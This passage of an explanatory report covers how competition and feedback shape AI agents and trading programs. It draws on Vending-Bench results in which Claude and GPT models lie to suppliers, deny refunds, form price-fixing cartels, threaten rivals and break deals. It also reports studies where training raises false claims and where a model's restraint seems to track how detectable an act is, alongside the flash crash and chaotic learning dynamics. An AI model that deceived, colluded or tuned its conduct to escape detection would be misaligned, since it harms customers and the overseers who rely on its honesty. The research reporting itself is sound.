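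## Competition that rewards bad conduct: simulated businesses and evolving populations

The number of copies of an agent in use depends partly on how well earlier copies performed. If deception helps agents win customers or contracts, selection pressure can make it more common even though nobody asked the agents to deceive.

Competition can reward bad conduct at three levels. Training changes the model itself. Developers and customers decide whether to keep using a model that stays the same, as when a shop adopts a pricing program because it is profitable. Strategies can also pass between agents, for example when a company copies an instruction that worked well for another agent, and this can change how a whole group behaves without changing any of the models in it.

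A remedy for deception has to address its source. Retraining a model may do little good if its deception comes from a copied instruction, and deleting the instruction won't help if the model learned to deceive in training.

### How quickly a small advantage spreads

Suppose 1% of the agents in a market are deceptive, and in each round they leave 5% more successors than honest agents do. The number of deceptive agents per honest agent after *n* rounds is

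1/99 × 1.05ⁿ

Deceptive agents make up half the market when this ratio reaches 1:

1.05ⁿ = 99, so *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 rounds

With an advantage of 20% per round, it takes only ln 99 / ln 1.2 ≈ 25 rounds. The change is easy to miss at first, because with the 5% advantage only 9% of the agents are deceptive after 47 rounds, halfway through. A round might last a minute if software copies instructions automatically, or months if it requires new models.

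The formula leaves out luck, which can wipe out a rare strategy before its advantage has much effect. It also assumes that the advantage stays the same however common deception becomes.

### When the advantage depends on the other agents

An aggressive strategy often does best while it is rare. The hawk–dove game, a standard model in evolutionary biology, shows why. Two agents compete for something worth 4 points. Two doves share it, and a dove gives way to a hawk. Two hawks fight, each with an even chance of winning, and the loser's injuries take 10 points off its score.

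| Average payoff | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (4 − 10)/2 = −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

If a share *p* of the agents are hawks, the average payoffs are:

hawk: −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 7*p*

dove: 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*

These are equal when *p* is 40%. Hawks do better than doves below that share and worse above it, so selection settles there. Every agent then averages 1.2 points, compared with 2 points if all were doves. A larger penalty for losing makes hawks rarer. If the penalty were 40 points, only 10% of the agents would be hawks, and everyone would average 1.8.

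Selection on relative performance can also favour harming rivals. Suppose an agent can spend $1 to make one rival lose $3. An agent that cares only about its own profit would never do this. But if a developer keeps agents according to how far they are ahead of their average rival, the act changes an agent's lead by

$3 / (number of rivals) − $1

The incentive is strongest in small groups. The agent gains $2 with one rival, breaks even with three, and loses 70 cents with ten.

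The Cooperative AI Foundation expects similar trouble inside teams if developers reward each agent for its own contribution to a joint task. Agents could learn to claim credit for others' work, or to hide how they did their own work so that others can't build on it.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, an AI testing company, has agents run simulated vending-machine businesses for a year. In the single-player test, Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500, bargains with suppliers by email, manages its stock and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that some suppliers are adversarial and that the published score is the average of five runs. The instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance.

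In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location, can email one another, and are also rewarded for relative performance. A digest page titled *Andon Labs* reports that the instructions include a threat to shut down underperforming agents.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Andon Labs tested in early 2026, lied to get better prices. According to the website Claude World, it got a 40% discount from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer who bought from nobody else. It had bought from other suppliers, and it placed only one more order with that one. It also refused refunds and praised this policy in its end-of-year review. In the Arena, it recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. The business magazine Inc. reported that it finished the single-player test with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro.

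Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes similar conduct by Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, two later Claude models. Their tactics included lying about refunds and using control over a rival's supplies to dictate its prices.

The Arena shows how models behave, but no model changes during a run, so any selection must have happened earlier. Anthropic gave some evidence of this in May 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. According to the card, the previous model's training had focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had unintentionally contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

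Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore overstates the improvement when it writes that all the misconduct disappeared. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether someone might report it for collusion, then agreed to the deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened price wars against agents that broke such agreements. When it declined to act unethically, it seemed to do so mostly to avoid punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave ethical reasons.

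Opus 4.8 was also a much worse businessman.

| Final balance in the single-player test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| High reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |

Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Longer reasoning may also explain part of the gap at maximum effort. Opus 4.8 reasoned about five times as long at that setting, and Andon Labs suspects that this filled its memory and made it forget more.

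### How far the change in training shows cause

To show that the training caused the dishonesty, Anthropic would have to compare two models that differed only in that training. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 probably differ in other ways, and the system card gives no figures for how much the business training contributed. Still, Anthropic can examine its own training in ways outsiders can't, and its explanation does not flatter the company.

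Weaker general business ability might partly explain why Opus 4.8 stopped lying, but probably not fully, since inventing a rival's quote takes little skill. The instruction to do whatever it takes can't explain the change if both models received it, but it makes the results a poor guide to how models would behave when a business owner asks for honest dealing. The models also often knew they were in a simulation, where no real person could lose money.

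Twelve days later, another Claude model showed some of the same misconduct. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and messages about coordination made up more than twice as large a share of all its emails.

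Anthropic had said in May that it was developing new training to improve business skills while keeping conduct ethical. If Fable 5 received no business training, such training can't be the only source of the misconduct.

Anthropic's general tests did not show the same decline. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, rates Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model had the best score on the company's automated audit, but has no section on Vending-Bench. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids while reaching a record average balance of $11,182. A broad audit can evidently miss conduct that appears when an agent is competing for money.

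Models from other companies also deceive their rivals. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of an Arena run with Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Sellers have a large incentive to undercut each other because Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose 300 customers each want a bottle. If three sellers keep to $2.15 and share the customers equally, each earns 100 × $0.65 = $65. A seller who charges $2.14 could take all the customers and earn 300 × $0.64 = $192, until the others respond.

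Misconduct did not always win, though. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in the comparison, but later runs by Andon Labs gave a similar result. In five Arena runs, a developer who kept only the most profitable model would have kept GPT-5.5, which refused to collude. Opus 4.8, which accepted proposals to collude, finished behind GPT-5.5, and Fable 5, the only model to propose collusion, finished behind both.

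### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied selection in training more directly. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini explained what they thought of the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred and discarded the other. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

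Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content such as false claims about a product. The results below are for the version with comments. Each row compares one trained model with its untrained original, but the paper's abstract sometimes pairs a gain from one model or method with a rise in deception from another.

| Model and task | Contests won against the original | Messages with false claims, before and after training |
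|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. For example, an untrained model wrote a pitch for a watch case without mentioning the material. After training, it described the material as soft and flexible silicone, which was not in the product description. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so an invented detail could persuade them, and training then reinforced the winning pitches.

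El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the figure for the simulated audience.

The increases in deception were mostly small in absolute terms. For example, training Llama added about three misleading sales pitches per thousand. Deception also didn't consistently rise with success. Qwen's sales barely rose, but it misled customers more often, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Training on any set of messages can change a model's style, so comparing these models with ones trained on randomly chosen messages would show more clearly how much the audience's preferences contributed to the changes.

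### Instructions that evolve by copying

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that includes such a comparison. It involves copied instructions and no training. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task.

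Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, each token an agent wrote cost one unit and mistakes cost nothing. The average agent there used 309 tokens at first, so it lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt after five rounds. Pilgrim and colleagues replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of one of the five most profitable agents' prompts. For comparison, they ran a version without money, removing two agents at random each round and copying others at random.

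| | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| First round, all versions | about 37% | about 310 |
| Last round, where mistakes cost money | 94% | 443 |
| Last round, where tokens cost money | 10% | 160 |
| Last round, without selection | 67% | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market for tokens, although the market did not penalise correct answers. Sonnet solves these problems more reliably when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Successful prompts told the agent to be "a silent calculator" or not to write a single word. Rewriting the prompts cannot by itself explain the collapse, because without selection the agents tended to write more and become more accurate, though that trend could have been chance.

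Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew what the market rewarded. The agents also received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have been scheming, and an inspector who questioned any single agent would have found no plan to cut corners.

Selection was also fast. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, all 20 final agents descended from a single original agent. On average, the leading family grew from one of 20 agents to 93% of the market. A constant advantage of about 25% per round would produce the same growth. Some of the growth was due to luck, since the leading family reached 32% even without selection.

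The experiment used one model on one kind of task, and its agents did not trade or communicate. Customers who checked their answers would soon leave a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the result applies best to work that customers rarely check. It shows that selection can degrade a trait it does not reward, but it does not show that selection produces deception.

Pilgrim and colleagues cite a study by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which deception did emerge. Agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. They began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. But each agent revised its own strategy, which is closer to deliberate learning than to selection among copies.

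### Cooperation across generations

Selection can also spread cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In each round, half of the agents could give some to a partner, who received twice the amount given. The roles then switched, with new partners. After the game, the better-performing half of the agents survived, and new agents devised their strategies with advice from the survivors.

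Under the same rules, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and earned more over ten generations. Agents based on Gemini 1.5 did not do so reliably, and those based on GPT-4o became less generous. These models are long obsolete. Vallinder and Hughes also acknowledge that something other than selection may have caused the changes, such as a model passing on more generous advice than it received. Their experiment had no version with random survival, which Pilgrim and colleagues later added to their own design to separate the effects of selection from other causes.

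### When honesty can win

In the donor game, an agent that keeps everything does best if nobody reacts. Vallinder and Hughes gave donors information about each recipient's reputation, which allowed them to refuse agents that had been selfish. Suppose a selfish act has a probability *q* of costing the agent its next gift. By keeping one unit, the agent saves 1 but loses a gift worth 2 with probability *q*. Giving pays if

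2*q* > 1, so *q* > 1/2

Reputation can therefore favour generosity if most selfish acts become known and other agents respond to them. The differences between the three models can't show how much reputation contributed in this experiment, because all three had the same information.

Repeated dealing works in a similar way. Suppose a lie to a supplier saves $40 once but ends a relationship worth $10 per order. If *w* is the chance that each order leads to another, an honest buyer can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) further orders, and honesty pays if

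$10 × *w*/(1 − *w*) > $40, so *w* > 80%

Opus 4.6 placed only one more order with the supplier it misled, so it had little to lose.

Agents that can choose their partners could also avoid known liars, but only if they can recognise one another. The models used pseudonyms in the Arena run with Sol, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). If a dishonest agent can return under a new name, it can escape its reputation. People may also fail to notice when an agent has served them badly. In Anthropic's Project Deal, participants rated a weaker agent's deals as just as fair as a stronger one's.

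Agents gain reputation only from good behaviour that others can observe. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits may depend more on how easy an act is to detect than on how much harm it does. The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly warns that if a developer adds a second model during training to penalise misconduct that still earns high rewards, the agents may learn to hide it better. Reputation among sellers can also hurt customers, since a cartel lasts longer if its members have good reason to trust one another.

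Developers can intervene more directly because, unlike nature, they decide which models to release. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 dispute in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned of AI systems that evolve, and Boudry replied that such systems are "domesticated, not feral". Anthropic's decision to drop the business training is an example of domestication. But if that training explains the difference in profits, dropping it also made Opus 4.8 earn over a quarter less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, even at the better of the two settings. Customers who compare models only by their final balance would choose Opus 4.7.

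## Feedback between trading programs: a $24 million book and the 2010 flash crash

Programs can drive one another to absurd results even when nobody selects or retrains them. In spring 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory searched Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers listed new copies for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

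Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, explains the prices with two simple rules. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't own a copy and hoped that its better customer ratings would attract a buyer anyway. It would then have had to buy the book from someone else, so its price had to be well above profnath's. But one full round of the two rules multiplies the price by

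0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

A $100 book whose price grows by almost 27% a round passes $1 million after 39 rounds, because ln 10,000 / ln 1.268 ≈ 38.8. Ten rounds of growth from the first prices Eisen saw give about $23.7 million, the peak that bordeebook's price reached on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If bordeebook's price had originally started near $134.97, the loop had run for about 41 days before anyone in the laboratory saw it.

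### When a loop runs away

The loop's gain, 1.268, is the factor by which a change is multiplied each time it goes around the loop, and it equals the product of all the programs' responses. A change grows if the gain exceeds 1 and fades if it is below 1. If profnath had undercut its rival by 25%, the gain would have been 0.75 × 1.270589 ≈ 0.95, and both prices would have fallen slightly every day. The false claim in a team of agents also spread when its multiplier per round exceeded 1.

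A loop with a gain below 1 can still do harm if the gain is close to 1. Suppose a share price falls by 1% and other traders react by selling, which pushes it down by a further *g*%. They react to that fall too, and so on:

total fall = 1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

With a gain of 0.5, the total fall is 2%. With a gain of 0.9, it is 10%.

These formulas assume that the programs' responses stay the same. Programs that learn from their results may instead circle without settling, or behave chaotically.

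### The crash of 6 May 2010

A year before Eisen's discovery, a much faster feedback loop hit the US stock market. Staff at two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it and released their findings in September 2010, which the CFTC lists under *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Most of the activity was in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth roughly $50,000.

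Traders were already nervous because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using a combination of manual trading and programs that also took price and time into account.

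The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold large positions for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini fell about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) points out that the program's selling raised the trading volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. Suppose each contract it sold led to *k* contracts of trading over the next minute, including resales. The program would then sell another 0.09*k* contracts, so the feedback gain is 0.09*k*. With *k* = 5, the gain is 0.45, and the program sells 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8 times as fast as it would without the feedback. If *k* exceeds about 11, the gain exceeds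 1 and the program keeps accelerating until it has nothing left to sell.

Fast traders can generate a lot of volume with little net buying. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. We can't infer the value of *k* from this, because these firms also trade heavily on ordinary days.

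By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders in the E-mini had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next seven minutes, while the E-mini was recovering, so the size of the sale can't explain the crash by itself. Selling was much more dangerous when few buyers were left than after they had returned.

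Some individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, and there were now few buyers for these orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

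### The dispute over the cause

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it, and identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts over the four days, so they could not have started or absorbed a sale of 75,000. The relationship between their trading and price changes was also much the same during the crash as before it.

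The fast traders may still have made the fall worse. The gain of a feedback loop depends on every part of it, so traders who behave as usual can amplify a fall when other buyers have gone. Just before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts while prices fell sharply. Slower market makers, who also trade on both sides of the market, held on to what they had bought until after the pause. But Kirilenko and colleagues warn that their statistics can't separate cause from effect, because traders both respond to prices and move them.

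Their paper is not independent of the regulators' report, which drew on an early version of it. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would execute immediately, which would make it less likely to have caused the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. They also suggested that the usual link between prices in the E-mini and in a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. US authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing in the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

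This evidence best fits the view that the sale triggered the crash in a weak market and other programs amplified it. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) likewise concludes that there was "no one culprit".

### Speed, common signals and similar strategies

A faster loop has the same gain but leaves people less time to step in. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* notes that the booksellers' programs seem to have checked each other's prices only once a day. If they had checked every second, the price would have risen from $100 to $1 million in 39 seconds. On 6 May 2010, the whole fall lasted less than 14 minutes, from the start of the sale to the pause.

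A common signal can make many programs act at once, and it is especially damaging if their own actions distort it. The fund's program relied on trading volume, which usually indicates that a market can absorb a large order when it is high. During the crash, much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth, so the signal was misleading. Stop-loss orders have a similar problem because they are triggered by a falling price, which other stop-loss orders push down further.

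Similar strategies raise the gain because the traders' reactions add up. Suppose each trader responds to a 1% fall in price either by selling enough to push it down another 0.08% or by buying enough to push it up 0.08%.

| Traders who respond | Gain | Total fall after a 1% shock |
|---|---|---|
| 5 sell | 0.40 | 1.7% |
| 10 sell | 0.80 | 5% |
| 7 sell and 3 buy | 0.32 | 1.5% |
| 13 sell | 1.04 | Continues until something changes |

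No single trader in this example is dangerous on its own, so a regulator who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Adding three more traders with the same strategy turns a 5% fall into a collapse. Traders that run on different models are no safer if they all have instructions to sell at the same loss, because the danger comes from how they respond to a fall.

### How trading halts help and when they hurt

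The exchange's software automatically paused E-mini trading when a chain of stop-loss orders was about to move the price by more than 6 index points, or roughly half a percent. For five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no order could execute. The price therefore couldn't fall and trigger more stop-loss orders, and buyers had time to return. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price.

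Prices began to recover right after the pause, which suggests that it helped, although we can't tell from one crash what would have happened without it. The pause lasted five seconds, which is a long time for a program that trades in milliseconds.

The pause covered only the E-mini, and the worst prices in individual shares came afterwards. The SEC and the exchanges responded with a trial rule that stopped trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes.

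A trading halt can deepen a fall in the market when traders expect it. Suppose trading stops once the market is down 5%, and it is already down 4%. An investor who had planned to sell over the next hour now has a reason to sell immediately, before trading stops. If many investors do this, the feedback gets stronger as the limit gets closer, and the halt helps cause the fall that triggers it. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016, and its shares reached the limit for the day on two of the first four trading days. The regulator then suspended the rule.

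Halting one market can also push the selling into another where similar assets still trade. A halt that covers every linked market avoids this, but it stops people who need to sell for unrelated reasons, such as to make a payment. If the programs restart after a halt with the same rules and no new buyers have arrived, the loop starts again.

### AI agents in financial markets

The Bank of England has quickly become more worried about such loops. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at present (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, Hall was warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder to find buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).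 According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same month, recent incidents illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and the dynamics between them.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, had set out the argument in June. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, warned that AI capabilities were growing faster than central banks had expected. Breeden also said, as quoted in Computer Weekly, that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. According to AGCC, a Scottish chamber of commerce, Breeden called for circuit breakers or kill switches that could stop trading across a whole market. A switch that turned off only the AI traders could backfire, because it would also remove any that were buying.

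Few AI agents have the freedom to start such a crash today. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, surveyed financial firms in 2026. The results appear in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story. Of the firms surveyed, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected to let them execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI make trading decisions on its own. Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported.

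The same survey suggests how firms could nevertheless fail together. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three companies accounted for 79% of the reported links to cloud and computing suppliers. Only 24% of the firms said they understood these outside systems in depth. A faulty update from one supplier could make many firms misjudge their risks at once, and if they all sold in response, this correlated failure would start a feedback loop.

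Language models might also make markets more stable. The booksellers' programs had no information about what a textbook is worth, but any current language model could tell that $1 million is too much. A trader that recognises when a price is far too low will buy, which reduces the gain of the feedback loop. This benefit appeared in the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, but it disappeared when all the models shared a mistake.

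Even a stable market of well-informed traders does not protect investors who follow trends. These positive-feedback investors buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research showing that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate them. If speculators push the price up, these investors buy and push it higher, and the speculators can then sell to them at a profit. In the simulation that 凤凰网 describes, the programs reached a manipulated price by responding to each other's trades, without communicating. Because this loop is profitable for the speculators, more capable agents might not stop it.

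Language models respond more slowly than conventional trading programs, which should slow any feedback loop between models. But they can write fast programs, as Anthropic's agents did when they flooded a job queue.

### Loops outside finance

Agents that exchange messages can form loops too. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when twenty researchers tried to make a group of agents fail. The agents ran on the models Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and had email accounts, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. Their failures included repeated loops of actions and uncontrolled use of computing resources.

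In one of the simplest cases, an agent told to check email and respond when appropriate kept answering emails it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers first had the agent devise its own way of tracking its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails.

That loop was within a single agent, and the remedy would not stop a loop between two. If both agents answer every unread email, each answer is a new unread email for the other. Every message gets one reply, so the gain is 1 and the exchange continues at a steady pace. In a group chat of four agents that all answer every message from the others, each message gets three replies. The gain is 3, and a single greeting leads to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 messages in the tenth round.

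Such loops may be rare when people supervise agents closely. Humans initiated most of the actions in the experiment, and the agents tended to ask for instructions even when told to act autonomously, so Shapira and colleagues offer little evidence of how often loops would arise among unsupervised agents. A limit on the number of replies in a conversation would end any such loop, much as a trading halt stops trading, but nobody would gain by rushing to send a message before the limit.

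## Learning agents that never settle: a routing game

The booksellers' programs applied the same rules every day. Programs that learn can drop a bad rule, but learning can also keep a group from ever reaching an equilibrium. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) proved this in *The route to chaos in routing games* for a simple situation in which many drivers choose between two roads every day, and each road gets slower as more of them use it.

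At equilibrium both roads take equally long, so no driver gains by switching. In this game, the equilibrium also minimises the drivers' average travel time, so any extra time they spend comes from failing to reach it.

The drivers use a standard learning rule called multiplicative weights. Each driver gives each road a weight and picks a road with probability proportional to its weight. After each day, the driver cuts each road's weight by a fixed percentage for every second that road took.

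Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two identical roads, and each driver adds half a second to the travel time on their road. Each second of travel time cuts a road's weight by 1%. If 600 drivers take road one, the trip takes 300 seconds there and 200 seconds on road two. The extra 100 seconds multiply road one's weight relative to road two's by 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so only about 350 drivers take road one the next day. Road two then has about 650 drivers, more than road one had the day before.

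In general, if *x* is the share of drivers on road one today and *b* is its share at equilibrium, tomorrow's share is

*x*′ = *x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*) exp(*a*(*x* − *b*)))

The number *a* measures how strongly the group reacts to an imbalance. It grows with the number of drivers, the delay each one adds and the learning rate, which here is the percentage cut. In the example, *a* is about 10.

### When the traffic settles

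The formula is easier to analyse in terms of the odds of taking road one:

*x*′/(1 − *x*′) = *x*/(1 − *x*) × exp(−*a*(*x* − *b*))

If road one has slightly more than its equilibrium share, the logarithm of the odds falls by *a*(*x* − *b*). Near equilibrium, a small change in this logarithm changes the share by *b*(1 − *b*) times as much. Therefore

*x*′ − *b* ≈ (1 − *ab*(1 − *b*)) × (*x* − *b*)

The factor 1 − *ab*(1 − *b*) is the slope of the map at equilibrium. It works like the gain of a feedback loop, except that it can be negative, which means that the drivers overshoot. An imbalance shrinks if the slope lies between −1 and 1. The slope is always below 1, so the condition for stability is

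*a* < 2/(*b*(1 − *b*))

For identical roads, *b* is 1/2 and the limit is 8, or about 800 drivers in the example. The table shows the share on road one when 60% of drivers start there.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 | Day 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 4 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| *a* = 10 | 60% | 36% | 70% | 24% | 81% | 16% | 85% | 15% |

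With *a* = 10, the traffic ends up alternating between 14.5% and 85.5%. This is a cycle, in which a group keeps returning to the same states in the same order.

The traffic goes through a phase transition at the limit, meaning that a small change in conditions abruptly changes the kind of behaviour. It settles at an even split when *a* = 7.9, but with only 2.5% more drivers, at *a* = 8.1, it alternates between about 40% and 60% indefinitely.

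Chotibut and colleagues show that the average travel time, as a multiple of the best possible, is

1 + (variance of *x*)/(*b*(1 − *b*))

With *a* = 10, this is 1 + 0.355²/0.25 ≈ 1.5, so the average trip takes 50% longer than at equilibrium. As *a* grows, nearly all the drivers move together and the average trip approaches twice the best possible time.

Averages over many days do not show the problem, because for any value of *a*, road one's average share is exactly *b* and the two roads have the same average delay. City planners who looked only at monthly totals would conclude that traffic was at equilibrium. The drivers' rule cannot detect the alternation either, because it only adds up past delays. A driver who noticed the pattern could take the empty road every day.

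### Unequal roads and chaos

When the roads differ, Chotibut and colleagues prove that the traffic becomes chaotic once *a* is large enough. A chaotic system follows rules with no randomness, but it behaves irregularly, and tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. As *a* increases, the two-day cycle typically gives way to a four-day cycle and then to longer ones, until no pattern remains.

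In the following example, road one carries 70% of the traffic at equilibrium and *a* is 16. The two starting points differ by one driver in a thousand.

| Share on road one | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 5 | Day 8 | Day 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First start | 60.0% | 88.1% | 71.5% | 49% | 62% |
| Second start | 60.1% | 88.0% | 71.2% | 54% | 47% |

The average trip here takes roughly 30% longer than at equilibrium.

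When the roads are unequal, the drivers' swings between them no longer cancel out as they do on identical roads. Road one can exceed its equilibrium share by at most 30 percentage points, while road two can exceed its own by up to 70, so drivers react more strongly to the worst jam on road two than to the worst jam on road one.

The proof depends on finding a three-day cycle. At *a* = 20, for example, road one's share can go from 97% to 13% to almost 100% and back to 97%. By a classic theorem, a map like this one with a three-day cycle also has cycles of every length, and starting points from which the traffic never settles into any cycle.

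### More players and more exploration

Real groups often have more than two options and more complicated interests. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied games with randomly generated payoffs. Their players favour actions that would have paid well in the past. Each round, a player discards a fraction *α* of its accumulated experience, and a number *β* measures how strongly it favours the best-looking action. If the players' payoffs are unrelated and there are very many possible actions, *p* players settle on a single equilibrium only when

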